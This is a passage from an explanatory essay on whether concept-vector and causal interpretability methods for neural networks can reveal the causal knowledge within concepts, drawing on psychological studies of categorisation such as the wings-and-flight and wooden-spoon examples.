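The same four cells can show which feature a network relies on, without anyone labelling them. Suppose its "dog" output is 0.95 for the spaniel, 0.90 for the fox, 0.10 for the chow chow and 0.02 for the parrot. On average, looking like a dog raises the output by 0.865, and having dogs for parents raises it by 0.065. The output therefore depends almost entirely on looks.

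### Cells that are almost empty

Ordinary collections of pictures contain few altered foxes. A set of 100 animals might have 49 spaniels, 49 parrots, the fox and the chow chow. To get a vector for looks, the analyst subtracts the average for the animals that don't look like dogs, (0, 0.02), from the average for those that do, (1, 0.98). The result is (1, 0.96), which is hardly better than the (1, 1) that spaniels and parrots alone would give.

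In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used similarly lopsided data to compare methods for correcting networks that rely on a misleading feature, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of smiling people. To find a vector for the watermark, they recommend comparing only pictures of the same class, so that smiling doesn't get mixed in. In the dog example, this means comparing the spaniels with the chow chow, all of which had dogs for parents. The difference is (1, 0), which represents only looks. But the result now depends heavily on a single chow chow, and on anything else unusual about it.

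In one test, a network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright. In 98% of the training pictures, the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer. The network learned to use the background, and its accuracy across the four groups averaged 51.1%, about the same as guessing. Two methods based on concept vectors raised the average to 78.6% and 79.6%.

A method that creates new examples raised it to 94.5%. The method alters a picture until the network's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If the correct answer is still the same, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label, which helps fill the nearly empty cells. This method had the highest average in six of the nine tests, but it brought no improvement in one test on images of breast cancer tissue.

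These results are good evidence that contrasting examples help, but they also show how much the method depends on knowledge from outside the original set. The teacher has to know the right answers. In this study, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The methods based on concept vectors need someone to mark which pictures contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this step but couldn't get good enough labels for four of their nine data sets.

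### Causes that no picture or text shows

Varying appearance and parentage independently leaves every other feature uncontrolled. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features produce more than a million. The analyst has to pick a few features that seem worth separating, and the examples don't determine which. Murphy and Medin raised the same difficulty about similarity, which nobody can measure before choosing which features to compare.

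Parentage is harder to handle than fur because photographs don't show it. The example with four cells gave the layer a unit for parentage, but no image network could have a unit that identified the altered fox's parentage. If the surgery is good enough, a photograph of the fox could match one of a spaniel in every pixel. Identical pictures produce identical activations, so no direction in any layer can separate them, however many such pairs the analyst adds. A network might detect visible traces of ancestry, such as the shape of a skull, but those are part of the animal's looks.

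Text does better because it can include the fact that an animal's parents were foxes, and this can change a language model's activations. A vector learned from such descriptions would represent what people write about parentage, not parentage itself. This is a smaller weakness than it seems, because people also rely on what they are told about parentage. Most dog owners, for example, have never met their dog's parents.

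If Medin and Ortony are right, people can believe that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger without having any idea what it is. An analyst couldn't build a four-cell probe set for a cause that nobody has identified, because that would mean sorting animals by whether they had it. The analyst could at most collect sentences in which people express the belief that such a cause exists.

Balancing the cells gives the analyst separate vectors for looks and parentage, but it also removes any sign of the causal link between them from the examples. Dogs usually look like dogs because their parents were dogs, so the two features go together in ordinary pictures. When all four cells are equally common, neither feature makes the other more likely.

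## Whether one direction can carry causal structure

A concept vector scores an input by a weighted sum, so raising one unit by a given amount changes the score by the same amount, whatever the values of the other units. But in causal knowledge, how one feature affects category membership often depends on other features. In the earlier example of birds' wings and flight, being able to fly made an animal with wings fit the category better and an animal without wings fit it worse.

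Long before anyone trained a CAV, psychologists asked whether human categories have to be linearly separable. Two categories are linearly separable if some weighted sum of features puts every member of one above a threshold and every member of the other below it. Prototype theories predict that people learn such categories more easily, because comparing something with a prototype means adding up the evidence from each feature. Exemplar theories don't predict this, because they hold that people compare new items with whole remembered examples.

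### Categories that no weighted sum can separate

Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, ran four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, describe the last of these. People sorted photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and type of smile. In the linearly separable version, a face belonged to a category if it had at least two of that category's three typical features. The other version had a structure like this one:

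| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| Dark short hair, closed smile | Light long hair, closed smile |
| Dark long hair, closed smile | Light short hair, open smile |
| Light long hair, open smile | Dark short hair, open smile |

No weighted sum can separate these two categories. Between them, the first and last faces in category A have each hair colour, hair length and smile exactly once, and so do the first and last faces in category B. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same total. But to separate the categories, it would have to put both faces of one pair above the threshold and both faces of the other below it, so their totals would differ.

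People made about as many mistakes in one version as in the other, which counts against prototype theories. But there were only 16 people in each group, and only 11 of the 32 mastered their categories. Those who learned the inseparable version were right 65% of the time. Going only by hair colour would get four of the six faces in the table above right, or 67%, so people may have been using a simple linear rule that gets some faces wrong.

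Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students, simple shapes instead of faces, and more training. This time the inseparable categories were easier to learn. Students who learned them were right 81% of the time during training and 92% of the time in a final test, compared with 75% and 84% for the separable categories. This is much stronger evidence against prototype theories, but it isn't evidence for causal knowledge. Each inseparable category contained two members that differed in only one feature, and exemplar theories predict that such close pairs help people learn.

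*Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) points out that most experiments of this kind used small categories that were hard to tell apart. It found signs that linear separability matters more when categories are larger and more distinct. Birds are a large and fairly distinct category, so a weighted sum may classify most of them well even if people can learn categories that no weighted sum fits.

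### How a theory changes what is easy to learn

Wattenmaker, Dewey, Murphy and Medin showed in 1986 that which category structure is easier to learn can depend on what people think the category is for. *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure* (Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne, 1995) summarises the results. In one experiment, the members of a linearly separable category had features such as "easy to grasp" and "made of metal", which seem largely unrelated. People learned the category much more readily after a hint that it had to do with whether an object would make a good hammer. Each of these features makes an object a better hammer, so it makes sense to add them up.

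In another experiment, people learned to tell house painters from construction workers. Without a hint, they found the linearly separable version easier. When they were told that painters may work on the interiors or the exteriors of houses, they found the version that wasn't linearly separable easier. Interior painters work inside all year, while exterior painters work outside and stop in winter. No single weight for "works outside" can capture this, because working outside counts toward being a painter if someone stops for the winter and against it if they don't.

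The subject matter also seems to make a difference. Wattenmaker notes in later work that people's decisions about other people often fit a weighted sum, but their decisions about objects rarely do.

The hint about painters might have worked only by reminding people that outdoor work and winter breaks go together, so Waldmann and colleagues used causal stories that nobody could have known beforehand. They gave 40 students cards describing people who varied in how thin, pale and sweaty they were. Half the students read that a new virus, stronger in some patients than in others, caused these signs. The other half read that the signs caused a new emotional response in anyone who saw them. The students then learned by trial and error which people had the disease or triggered the response.

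For some students, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of the three signs were strong, which is a linearly separable rule. For others, it was "yes" if thinness and sweating were both strong or both weak. The table shows the average number of mistakes.

| Rule | The virus causes the signs | The signs cause the response |
|---|---|---|
| At least two signs are strong | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Thinness and sweating match | 29.3 | 44.3 |

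If a virus causes the signs, a strong virus should make them all strong and a weak one should make them all weak, so it makes sense for the signs to match. If the signs cause the response, a person with three weak signs should be the least likely to trigger it, but under the matching rule such a person did. Students who had read that the signs cause the response got this kind of card wrong 8.2 times out of 16 on average, compared with 2.6 for students who had read about the virus.

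With the virus story, the matching rule was about as easy as the other rule, not easier. Waldmann and colleagues had expected this, because students could also take the story to mean that one group had a strong form of the virus and the other a weak form. Still, both groups of students saw the same cards and had to give the same answers, so the difference in their results came from the direction of the causal arrows.

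### Large wooden spoons

Everyday categories show the same pattern. In *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, Medin and Shoben (1988) asked students to rate, for instance, how typical a wooden spoon is of large spoons and how typical a large spoon is of wooden spoons. The table shows the average of the two ratings for each combination.

| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
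| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

People generally consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but being small raised the typicality rating of a metal spoon by about 2.8 points and lowered that of a wooden spoon by 4.7. A model that gives size one fixed weight and material another can't reproduce this. Medin and Shoben found similar violations of such a model for 19 of their 20 nouns, though they had deliberately picked nouns whose features were likely to be connected.

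They explain the result by what spoons are for. People use wooden spoons for stirring, especially when they don't want to scratch the pan, and metal spoons for both stirring and eating. But someone who had only noticed which spoons are usually in a kitchen drawer could give the same ratings without knowing the reason.

Another of their results is harder to explain by correlation alone. Students rated brown grass a fairly typical example of short grass (6.61), but short grass a much less typical example of brown grass (3.83). Medin and Shoben suggest that whatever turns grass brown probably also makes it short, but that what makes it short doesn't necessarily turn it brown. They mention this only in passing, because such asymmetries were rare.

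How similar two features are can also depend on the noun they describe. In a second experiment, students most often chose grey and black as the most similar pair of colours for clouds, but white and grey for hair. Medin and Shoben think causal knowledge is part of the reason, since grey and black clouds are both signs of a storm. A single fixed vector for "grey" could not capture this difference, but a network could if its activation for "grey" depended on the noun.

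### Why the table for wings and flight defeats a weighted sum

The spoon ratings and the table for wings and flight have the same shape. With a causal link from wings to flight, the likelihoods in the earlier example were 0.608 for a bird with both features, 0.192 for wings only, 0.040 for flight only and 0.160 for neither. Let W be 1 if an animal has wings and 0 if it doesn't, and let F do the same for flight. A weighted sum has the form

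score = c + aW + bF

An animal with both features scores c + a + b, and one with only wings scores c + a. The first has to score higher, so b must be positive. An animal with neither feature scores c, and one that only flies scores c + b. The animal with neither feature has to score higher, so b must also be negative. Since b can't be both, no weighted sum of the two features puts the four animals in the right order. Passing the score through a function that always rises, such as one that turns scores into probabilities, doesn't change the order.

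The causal link causes this. If wings and flight were independent, the likelihood of each combination would be the product of two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so its logarithm would be exactly a weighted sum. Flight would add ln(0.648/0.352), or about 0.61, to an animal's score whether or not it had wings.

The proof is about ranking animals, which is harder than sorting them into two groups. A weighted sum can make any single cut in this table. The analyst can use the direction (1, 1) to accept only birds with both features, or (1, −1) to accept everything except flight without wings. A CAV is a single direction, so it cannot make both cuts.

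With a stronger link, even a single cut can be impossible. In the earlier example with a link of 0.98 and a background rate of 0.02, animals with both features or neither fit the category far better than animals with just one. A cut that accepts animals with both or neither and rejects those with just one has the same structure as the example of the exterior and interior painters.

Some causal links, however, do not prevent a weighted sum from ranking animals correctly. If the strength of the link stays at 0.7 but the background rate of flight rises to 0.6, the likelihoods are 0.704 for both features, 0.120 for flight only, 0.096 for wings only and 0.080 for neither. A weighted sum with a weight of 2 for flight and 1 for wings reproduces this order. A vector that ranks animals correctly is therefore not evidence that the features are causally unconnected.

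People's ratings show a kind of pattern that a weighted sum can't produce. Among Rehder's students who had learned that three features cause a fourth, adding only the effect to an animal with none of the features lowered its rating by 43.7 points. In a weighted sum, the effect would lower every rating by that amount. An animal with all four features was rated 91.0, so one with the three causes but no effect would be rated 134.7, on a scale that ends at 100.

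### Adding a coordinate for the combination

A defender of vectors has a good reply. The proof assumes that the only coordinates are wings and flight, but a network is free to compute others. Suppose a layer has a third coordinate that is 1 if an animal has both features and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum can then reproduce the logarithm of every likelihood in the table:

ln(likelihood) = −1.83 + 0.18W − 1.39F + 2.54WF

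For a bird with both features, this gives −1.83 + 0.18 − 1.39 + 2.54 = −0.50, and e^(−0.50) is about 0.61. For an animal that flies without wings, it gives −1.83 − 1.39 = −3.22, and e^(−3.22) is about 0.040. It also gives the correct values for the other two cases.

A network can easily compute the third coordinate with a unit that adds W and F, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. This unit outputs 1 for an animal with both features and 0 for the rest. Most image networks are made of similar units. So a direction that ranks the animals correctly may be missing from one layer and present in the next.

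The reply succeeds, but it makes the result less informative. The equation has four adjustable numbers and the table has four entries, so the equation would fit any four likelihoods equally well. With enough coordinates for combinations, a weighted sum can reproduce any pattern. We therefore learn little about what a concept contains from the fact that a linear classifier can read it from a deep layer.

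The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Waldmann and colleagues raise this problem for psychological models that add a cue for each combination, and note that limiting the cues to pairs doesn't work, because people can learn categories that depend on three features at once. Medin and Shoben similarly doubt that people store every correlation they use. They think people work out many of them only when needed, such as how a bird's size relates to its colour, its song, its feet and whether it migrates. A trained network likewise needs to have learned only the combinations that matter.

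The weights are also easy to misread. Flying raises the score of an animal with wings by 2.54 − 1.39 = 1.15 and lowers the score only of animals without wings, but a reader who looked at flight's weight of −1.39 alone could conclude that flying counts against being a bird.

The TCAV score can be wrong in the same way. Suppose an analyst finds a vector for flight in this layer by subtracting the average activation of animals that can't fly from that of animals that can. If the probe set has equal numbers of all four kinds of animal, the vector is (0, 1, 0.5). The derivative of the "bird" score along it is −1.39 + 0.5 × 2.54 = −0.12 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0, and flight appears to push predictions away from "bird". If the set has the four kinds in the proportions found among birds, the vector is about (0.39, 1, 0.94) and the derivative is 1.07, so the TCAV score is 1.

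An earlier layer would be a better place to look for the interaction. Before the network has computed the combination, the derivative for flight can differ from one picture to the next, and an analyst could find the interaction by comparing animals with and without wings. The interaction doesn't show up in the usual score because that score counts signs across all the pictures together.

### Directions that change between layers

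Nicolson and colleagues give a precise test of whether vectors in two layers represent the same thing. The analyst moves an activation along the vector in the earlier layer and runs the network up to the later one. The vectors are consistent if this always gives the same result as running the network first and then moving along the later vector. They argue that CAVs cannot pass this test, and recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

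In the network with the extra coordinate, giving wings to an animal that can't fly changes the later layer's activation by (1, 0, 0), because only the coordinate for wings rises. If the animal can fly, the change is (1, 0, 1), because the coordinate for the combination rises too. No single vector in the later layer matches both changes. Inconsistency between layers can therefore be a sign that the network has combined features, and not just a fault in the method.

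Nicolson and colleagues also define entanglement, where a vector for one concept also represents another. A vector for "striped" is entangled with "red" if every red picture in a probe set scores higher on it than every picture that isn't red. The TCAV score for stripes then includes the effect of redness. They list nine published papers, several of them on medical images, that could have benefited from checking for entanglement.

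The angle between two concept vectors can't show which feature causes the other, because the angle is the same whichever vector comes first. If the vectors for wings and flight are entangled, meaning that they point in similar directions, this doesn't show that the network has learned that wings make flight possible. It doesn't even show that the two features are causally connected, since a common cause or a biased set of photographs could produce the same angle. Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking for the dependencies one would expect between related concepts, which requires an analyst who already knows what those dependencies are.

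### Regions in place of directions

Another option is to give up the flat boundary. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that nothing in a classifier's training requires it to make concepts linearly separable. Suppose a network that has learned to distinguish tigers, lions, cows and zebras puts their activations at the four corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

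Crabbé and van der Schaar take any point in the activation space and compute its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones. A positive result means that striped pictures predominate nearby. A classifier with a curved boundary then marks out the concept's region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region.

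They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of bird. The regions identified concepts in new examples more accurately than CAVs did, especially in the last layers. They then compared each method's scores with how often members of a class have the concept, according to human labels. The correlation was 1.00 for regions and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds, where TCAV wrongly associated American crows with yellow wings.

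The comparison of scores is somewhat unfair to TCAV, which is meant to measure a concept's influence on a class. That influence can differ from how common the concept is in the class. The score for regions counts how many members of the class have the concept, so it was bound to do better on a test of how common the concept is. If a network represented wing colour but ignored it when naming the species, crows could still get a high region score for black wings.

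A flat boundary is sometimes enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men. The network received the two scores that doctors use to work out a cancer's grade, but not the grade itself. A classifier with a flat boundary could still identify each grade from the network's last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. One would expect this kind of result if deep layers compute useful combinations of their inputs.

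A region can also fit a causal pattern without showing what produced it. For example, a region containing the animals with both wings and flight and the animals with neither would fit the category well when the causal link is strong. It would show which animals the network groups together, but not that wings make flight possible.

### Several directions at once

Some concepts need more than one dimension because of their shape. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This allows Sunday to be next to Monday, whereas a single direction would have to put the days on a line, with the first and last far apart. Other methods replace a concept's vector with a flat, multidimensional subspace.

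Xiong (2026) proposes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that a concept is a set of directions, each with a threshold. In Xiong's example, a bird is something that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs. Each attribute has a direction, and anything past all three thresholds is in the region for "bird". Adding "can hunt" gives the smaller region for "eagle". The concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two have a most general concept below them and a most specific one above them. Xiong tested the idea on concepts from WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations, and reports that language model embeddings encode such lattices.

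This explains how one concept can include another better than a single direction does. But it also revives the definitional view, which has trouble with penguins because they are birds that can't fly. Xiong avoids strict definitions by letting attributes apply to different degrees, so each concept becomes a list of strengths, which is close to a prototype. The list for "bird" would have one entry for wings and another for flight, but none for the fact that wings make flight possible. An analyst could add an attribute such as "flies only if it has wings", but would need to know about the connection first.

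In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) look for relations between concepts more directly. They give a language model a phrase such as "Tokyo is part of" and find a linear map (a grid of weights) that turns the model's activation for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer into its activation for "Japan" in a later one. Running the map backwards gives a vector for "part of Japan". They then check whether the vector picks out the right places and whether it can change the model's answers. For example, subtracting "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and adding "part of Germany" should make the model more likely to answer "Germany".

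On Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, these vectors identified the right parent concept 75% of the time and changed the answer as intended 56% of the time. The figures were 55% and 35% for vectors from a linear classifier, which resemble standard CAVs, and 40% and 16% for vectors that averaged the examples. Random directions almost never changed the answer as intended. This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's answers. But a vector can identify a relation well without giving much control over it. For animals and plants, the vectors for Qwen3 14B, a larger model from Alibaba, were right 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time.

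The relation "is part of" is in the map here, not in any one vector. When Sakata and colleagues limited the number of dimensions the map could use, both results were best at about 150 to 250 dimensions. So working out the right vectors for a whole set of concepts took a map with far more than one dimension, even though "part of Japan" is still one vector.

They also tested whether changing one link would change what follows from it. In one case, they edited the activation for Tiberias, a city in Israel, to make the model output Morocco as the city's country. The model then also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. A list of separate facts wouldn't change this way, so the result looks like evidence of a structured theory.

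The averages are less encouraging. When an edit should have changed the country, the region and the continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the model had derived the continent from the new country, the continent shouldn't have changed twice as often as the country. Perhaps the edit made the city seem more African in general. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change passes from one level to the next. In any case, a hierarchy of places isn't a causal model, since being in Japan doesn't cause a city to be in Asia.

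### Explanations that reproduce the output

A set of vectors might fully account for what a network does even if it leaves out causal relations. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja test this for concept vectors that an algorithm found without a probe set. They try to rebuild the network's output from the vectors and the importance the explanation gives each one. The explanation is faithful if the rebuilt output is close to the real one for every class.

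Again, a flexible enough method can read almost anything. One earlier measure used a small network, with about a million parameters, trained to rebuild the original network's output. The small network matched the original's top answer 97.6% of the time when the concept vectors were random, and 9% of the time when the explanation was perfect. Another measure did not use the importance scores, so it gave a perfect result even when those scores were random.

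Kumar and Ahuja replace these with a plain weighted sum that has nothing to train. On their measure, a perfect explanation gets the best possible score and random ones get worse scores. By this standard, many explanations that look convincing to people are not faithful. They also criticise the common practice of testing a concept by setting it to zero, because the result may not resemble any real activation. In the example of wings and flight, setting the third coordinate to zero for a bird with both features gives (1, 1, 0), which no picture could produce because it stands for an animal that has wings and flies but doesn't have both.

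Their measure applies only to a network's final layer, where the network computes its output as a weighted sum, so any interaction between features must occur in earlier layers. The weights 0.18, −1.39 and 2.54 would therefore receive a perfect score if the last layer had coordinates for wings, flight and their combination. The explanation would be completely faithful to that layer but would not show why flight counts in favour of some animals and against others.

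### The same weights from opposite causes

A direction can show that a layer holds information about a concept in a form that later layers could easily use. If moving along the direction changes the network's answers as expected, as it often did for Sakata and colleagues, that change also shows that the network uses something in that direction. But a direction can't show which features cause which, even when it fits perfectly.

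Suppose the arrow in the example is reversed, so that flight causes wings. Say 64.8% of birds fly, flight causes wings with probability 0.864, and the background rate of wings is 0.545. A bird that flies then has wings with probability 1 − 0.136 × 0.455, or about 0.938. The likelihood of both features is 0.648 × 0.938 = 0.608, as before. The other three likelihoods are also the same, so the weights are too.

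With more features, the direction of causation can affect which features occur together, because effects of a shared cause tend to co-occur and independent causes of a shared effect don't. An analyst who had weights for enough combinations of features could therefore rule out some causal models, but not all of them, because a chain in which A causes B and B causes C can produce the same likelihoods as one in which C causes B and B causes A.

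The two models of birds make different predictions about removing a bird's wings. The probability that the bird can fly falls to 0.2, the background rate, if wings cause flight, but stays at 0.648 if flight causes wings. The vector is the same under both models, although anyone who knows what wings are for can tell which model is right.

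## Whether causal methods recover the knowledge inside a concept

Most methods that use interventions were designed to measure something other than a network's causal knowledge. They still seem like a good way to measure that knowledge, because only an intervention, such as removing a bird's wings, can distinguish the two causal models of birds.

Researchers use the word "causal" for three different relations. Take a language model that diagnoses flu from messages:

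- Mentioning a runny nose makes the model more likely to answer "flu". This is a concept's effect on the output.
- In someone with flu, the virus makes the nose run. This is causation in the world.
- The model may represent that the virus makes the nose run, and not only that the two go together. This is the model's causal knowledge.

CaCE measures a concept's effect on a network's output. The knowledge-based view concerns people's beliefs about what causes what in the world. If a network had such beliefs, they would be part of its causal knowledge.

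A concept can affect a model's output even when causation in the world runs the other way. In LIBERTy's disease task, Toker and colleagues made the disease the root cause of the symptoms, so giving someone a headache has no effect on their disease. But when they changed the headache in a text, all five models changed their diagnoses, with the changes in probability across the possible diagnoses adding up to between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model. The models were right to respond, because a headache is evidence about its cause. But these numbers don't show whether any of the models had learned that the disease causes the headache.

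### Changing one concept and nothing else

Goyal and colleagues define CaCE with a structural causal model in which a single random process produces all the concepts in a picture. No equation makes one concept depend on another, so overriding one leaves the others unchanged. They call this an important assumption and warn that it may fail if some concepts exclude each other. For example, if the only bird in a picture is a chick, making it an adult also means that it is no longer a chick.

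The assumption suits their red and green bars, because a program can recolour a bar without turning it. Causally linked features are harder to change separately. If an analyst edits the wings out of a photograph of a flying robin but holds flight fixed, the result is a wingless bird in mid-air. The network probably never saw anything like this in training, so its response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary birds. If the analyst also puts the robin on the ground, the edit changes both wings and flight.

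Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score for "bird" is 0.1 + 0.2W + 0.6F, where W and F stand for having wings and flying. Adding wings while holding flight fixed raises the score by 0.2. If flight instead depends on wings as in the earlier example, an animal flies with probability 0.76 if it has wings and 0.2 if it doesn't. Adding wings then raises the average score by 0.536, from 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22 to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.756.

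An analyst who thought that flight causes wings would get different answers again. Adding flight would also give some animals wings, so its effect would be larger than 0.6. The table uses the two causal models of birds that produce exactly the same mix of features.

| The analyst's graph | Effect of adding wings | Effect of adding flight |
|---|---|---|
| No link between wings and flight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
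| Wings cause flight | 0.536 | 0.6 |
| Flight causes wings | 0.2 | 0.679 |

The model is the same in every row. It adds separate contributions from wings and flight and contains no link between them, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.536 comes entirely from the analyst's beliefs about birds. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that people could use a wrong graph to hide a biased system. For example, an employer whose hiring model rewards long experience could leave out the arrow from gender to experience and report only gender's direct effect.

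The graphs in LIBERTy also come from the researchers, and GPT-4o is not given them when it writes the texts. Toker and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't show how language models represent anything internally.

The model itself could also supply the link between wings and flight. Suppose a language model is given a text that describes an animal with wings but doesn't mention flight. If the model infers that the animal probably flies, its score for "bird" could rise by 0.536 after an edit that only added wings. To check, an analyst could find the part of the activation that represents flight and hold it at its value from before the edit. If the score now rises by only 0.2, the rest of the effect went through the model's representation of flight. This wouldn't prove that the model has causal knowledge, because a model that had only learned that winged things usually fly would behave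 the same way.

Describing the effect on the output in more detail doesn't solve this problem. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) test whether a network has learned to treat a concept as necessary or sufficient for a class. For fever and flu, an analyst retrains a copy of the network's later layers to detect fever, then runs the copy and the original on a large set of unlabelled cases. If the original never predicts flu where the copy detects no fever, fever is necessary for that prediction. If the original always predicts flu where the copy detects fever, fever is sufficient. The method distinguishes relationships that a single average effect would not, and it works for concepts that a linear classifier can't detect. But a network could learn that flu never occurs without fever whether fever causes flu or flu causes fever.

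### Networks built around a causal graph

Some researchers build networks that must reason along a causal graph, so that nobody needs to guess which links the networks use. They start from the concept bottleneck model, a network that first decides which of a list of named concepts apply to an input and then uses only those concepts to choose an answer. In the standard version, arrows run from every concept to the answer but not between concepts. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that such explanations can mislead. If an explanation attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to both "smoker" and "cough", a reader might think that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer.

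In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) let a network learn arrows between concepts. The network first predicts every concept from the input. It then predicts each concept again, mainly from the first predictions of the other concepts, using a table of weights that sets how much each concept contributes to every other. Training removes small weights and penalises loops, and the remaining weights form the graph. A user can set one concept and see the change pass along the arrows.

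To test this, Dominici and colleagues fixed all the concepts that a given concept points to and then changed that concept. In their graph models, the change had no effect further along. In ordinary bottleneck models, between 98% and 100% of the effect remained. The graph models' result follows from their design, since a change can travel only along the arrows, but it gives users a guarantee that ordinary bottleneck models lack. On photographs of celebrities, the graph model was also nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, labelling 78.2% of the facial attributes correctly compared with 79.6%.

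The arrows show how the network reaches its predictions, and Dominici and colleagues stress that they need not match causal relations in the world. A network might infer smoking from lung cancer, and a heart attack from smoking. It could predict heart attacks well this way, even though smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. The order of a network's inferences can therefore differ from what it represents about causes. A doctor likewise infers a disease from a cough while knowing that the disease causes the cough.

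The labels used in training may not determine the direction of an arrow either. Dominici and colleagues set the starting weights by conditional entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about one concept remains once another is known. In the example of wings and flight, learning whether a bird flies leaves 0.57 bits of uncertainty about its wings, while learning whether it has wings leaves 0.78 bits about flight. This difference doesn't establish a direction, because both numbers come from the table of likelihoods, which fits either direction.

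Their results on faces suggest that the directions of the arrows are unstable. In one learned graph, attractiveness leads to wearing lipstick. In a counterfactual example from the same set of photographs, adding lipstick makes the network label the face attractive and heavily made up. A graph without loops can't include both effects, so the arrow apparently pointed different ways in different versions of the network.

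This approach also can't explain an existing network that was built another way. To do that, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) train a second model to imitate the network and present its scores through a causal graph. In their toy example about cardiac arrest, a low chance of smoking lowers the estimate for cholesterol but raises the one for weight. Dominici and colleagues object that a model can match a network's predictions without reaching them the same way. That seems right, and it applies to any explanation that works by imitating the network.

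De Felice and colleagues use outside knowledge when choosing the direction of causal links between concepts. When no human expert supplies the concepts, a language model proposes them and another model labels the examples. A statistical search then links concepts that depend on each other, leaving a link's direction open when the data don't determine it. For each open link, the researchers ask a language model with access to relevant documents for the direction ten times and use the most common answer. They then train a network that predicts each concept from its causes in the resulting graph.

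The graphs were checked on problems where the correct graph was known. On a problem with 17 true arrows, the statistical search alone made 17 mistakes, and the language model reduced these to 7. On a weather-forecasting problem with 66 true arrows, the search made 22 mistakes, and the language model corrected none of them.

Another experiment used pictures of coloured digits in which every odd digit was green. The search linked colour with being odd, and the language model correctly removed the link. The resulting graph was right about digits, but it omitted the network's reliance on colour. The part of the network that processes the pictures had still learned to use colour, and it failed when the researchers reversed the colours. Accuracy at telling odd from even rose to about 90% only when they supplied the network with each digit's identity.

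De Felice and colleagues also prove that their kind of network can approximate any function, whatever graph the network has, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that the graph's arrows are right. Their method puts causal knowledge into a network, which is useful to someone who wants the network to reason as experts do. It doesn't reveal what causal knowledge an existing network already contains.

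### Swapping parts of two runs

Causal abstraction works on existing networks. The analyst writes down a simple algorithm with named steps that might describe what the network does, then tests whether some part of the network corresponds to each step.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a network receives two pairs of items and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Given AA and BC, it finds a match only on the left, so it outputs "no". Given DE and FF, it finds no match on the left. If we copy only this left-hand result into the run on AA and BC, the algorithm has no match on either side and outputs "yes".

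The analyst makes the same swap in the network by copying the part of the activation that should hold the left-hand result. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", and its answers keep matching the algorithm's over many such swaps, the analyst concludes that the network carries out the algorithm. The same procedure could test whether a network infers that a bird can fly because it has wings before answering a question about the bird.

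A step may be spread across many units, so the analyst has to find it first. The usual method, from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains an alignment map that turns the activation into new coordinates, a few of which encode the step. Their map is linear, which fits the idea that concepts are directions.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, an alignment map exists that fits any algorithm to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that every input produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then do nearly all the computation itself, by identifying the inputs in a swap from their activations, computing the answer the algorithm would give, and producing an activation that leads the network to that answer.

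Their experiments suggest that an algorithm can agree with a network even when the network doesn't solve the task. In one experiment, language models completed sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The algorithm identifies the order of the names and uses it to pick the recipient. With a flexible map, this algorithm agreed with the network in 100% of test cases, even for untrained models with random weights. With a linear map, agreement was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model.

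This is a convincing case against unrestricted maps, though the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. In another task, one algorithm agreed with the network only about half the time even with a flexible map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. The results are weaker evidence against linear maps, which did distinguish the trained model from the untrained ones.

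But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also use linear maps to match brain activity with models, and that critics have called such maps both too permissive and too restrictive. At the time, nobody had found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks trained to repeat sequences do.

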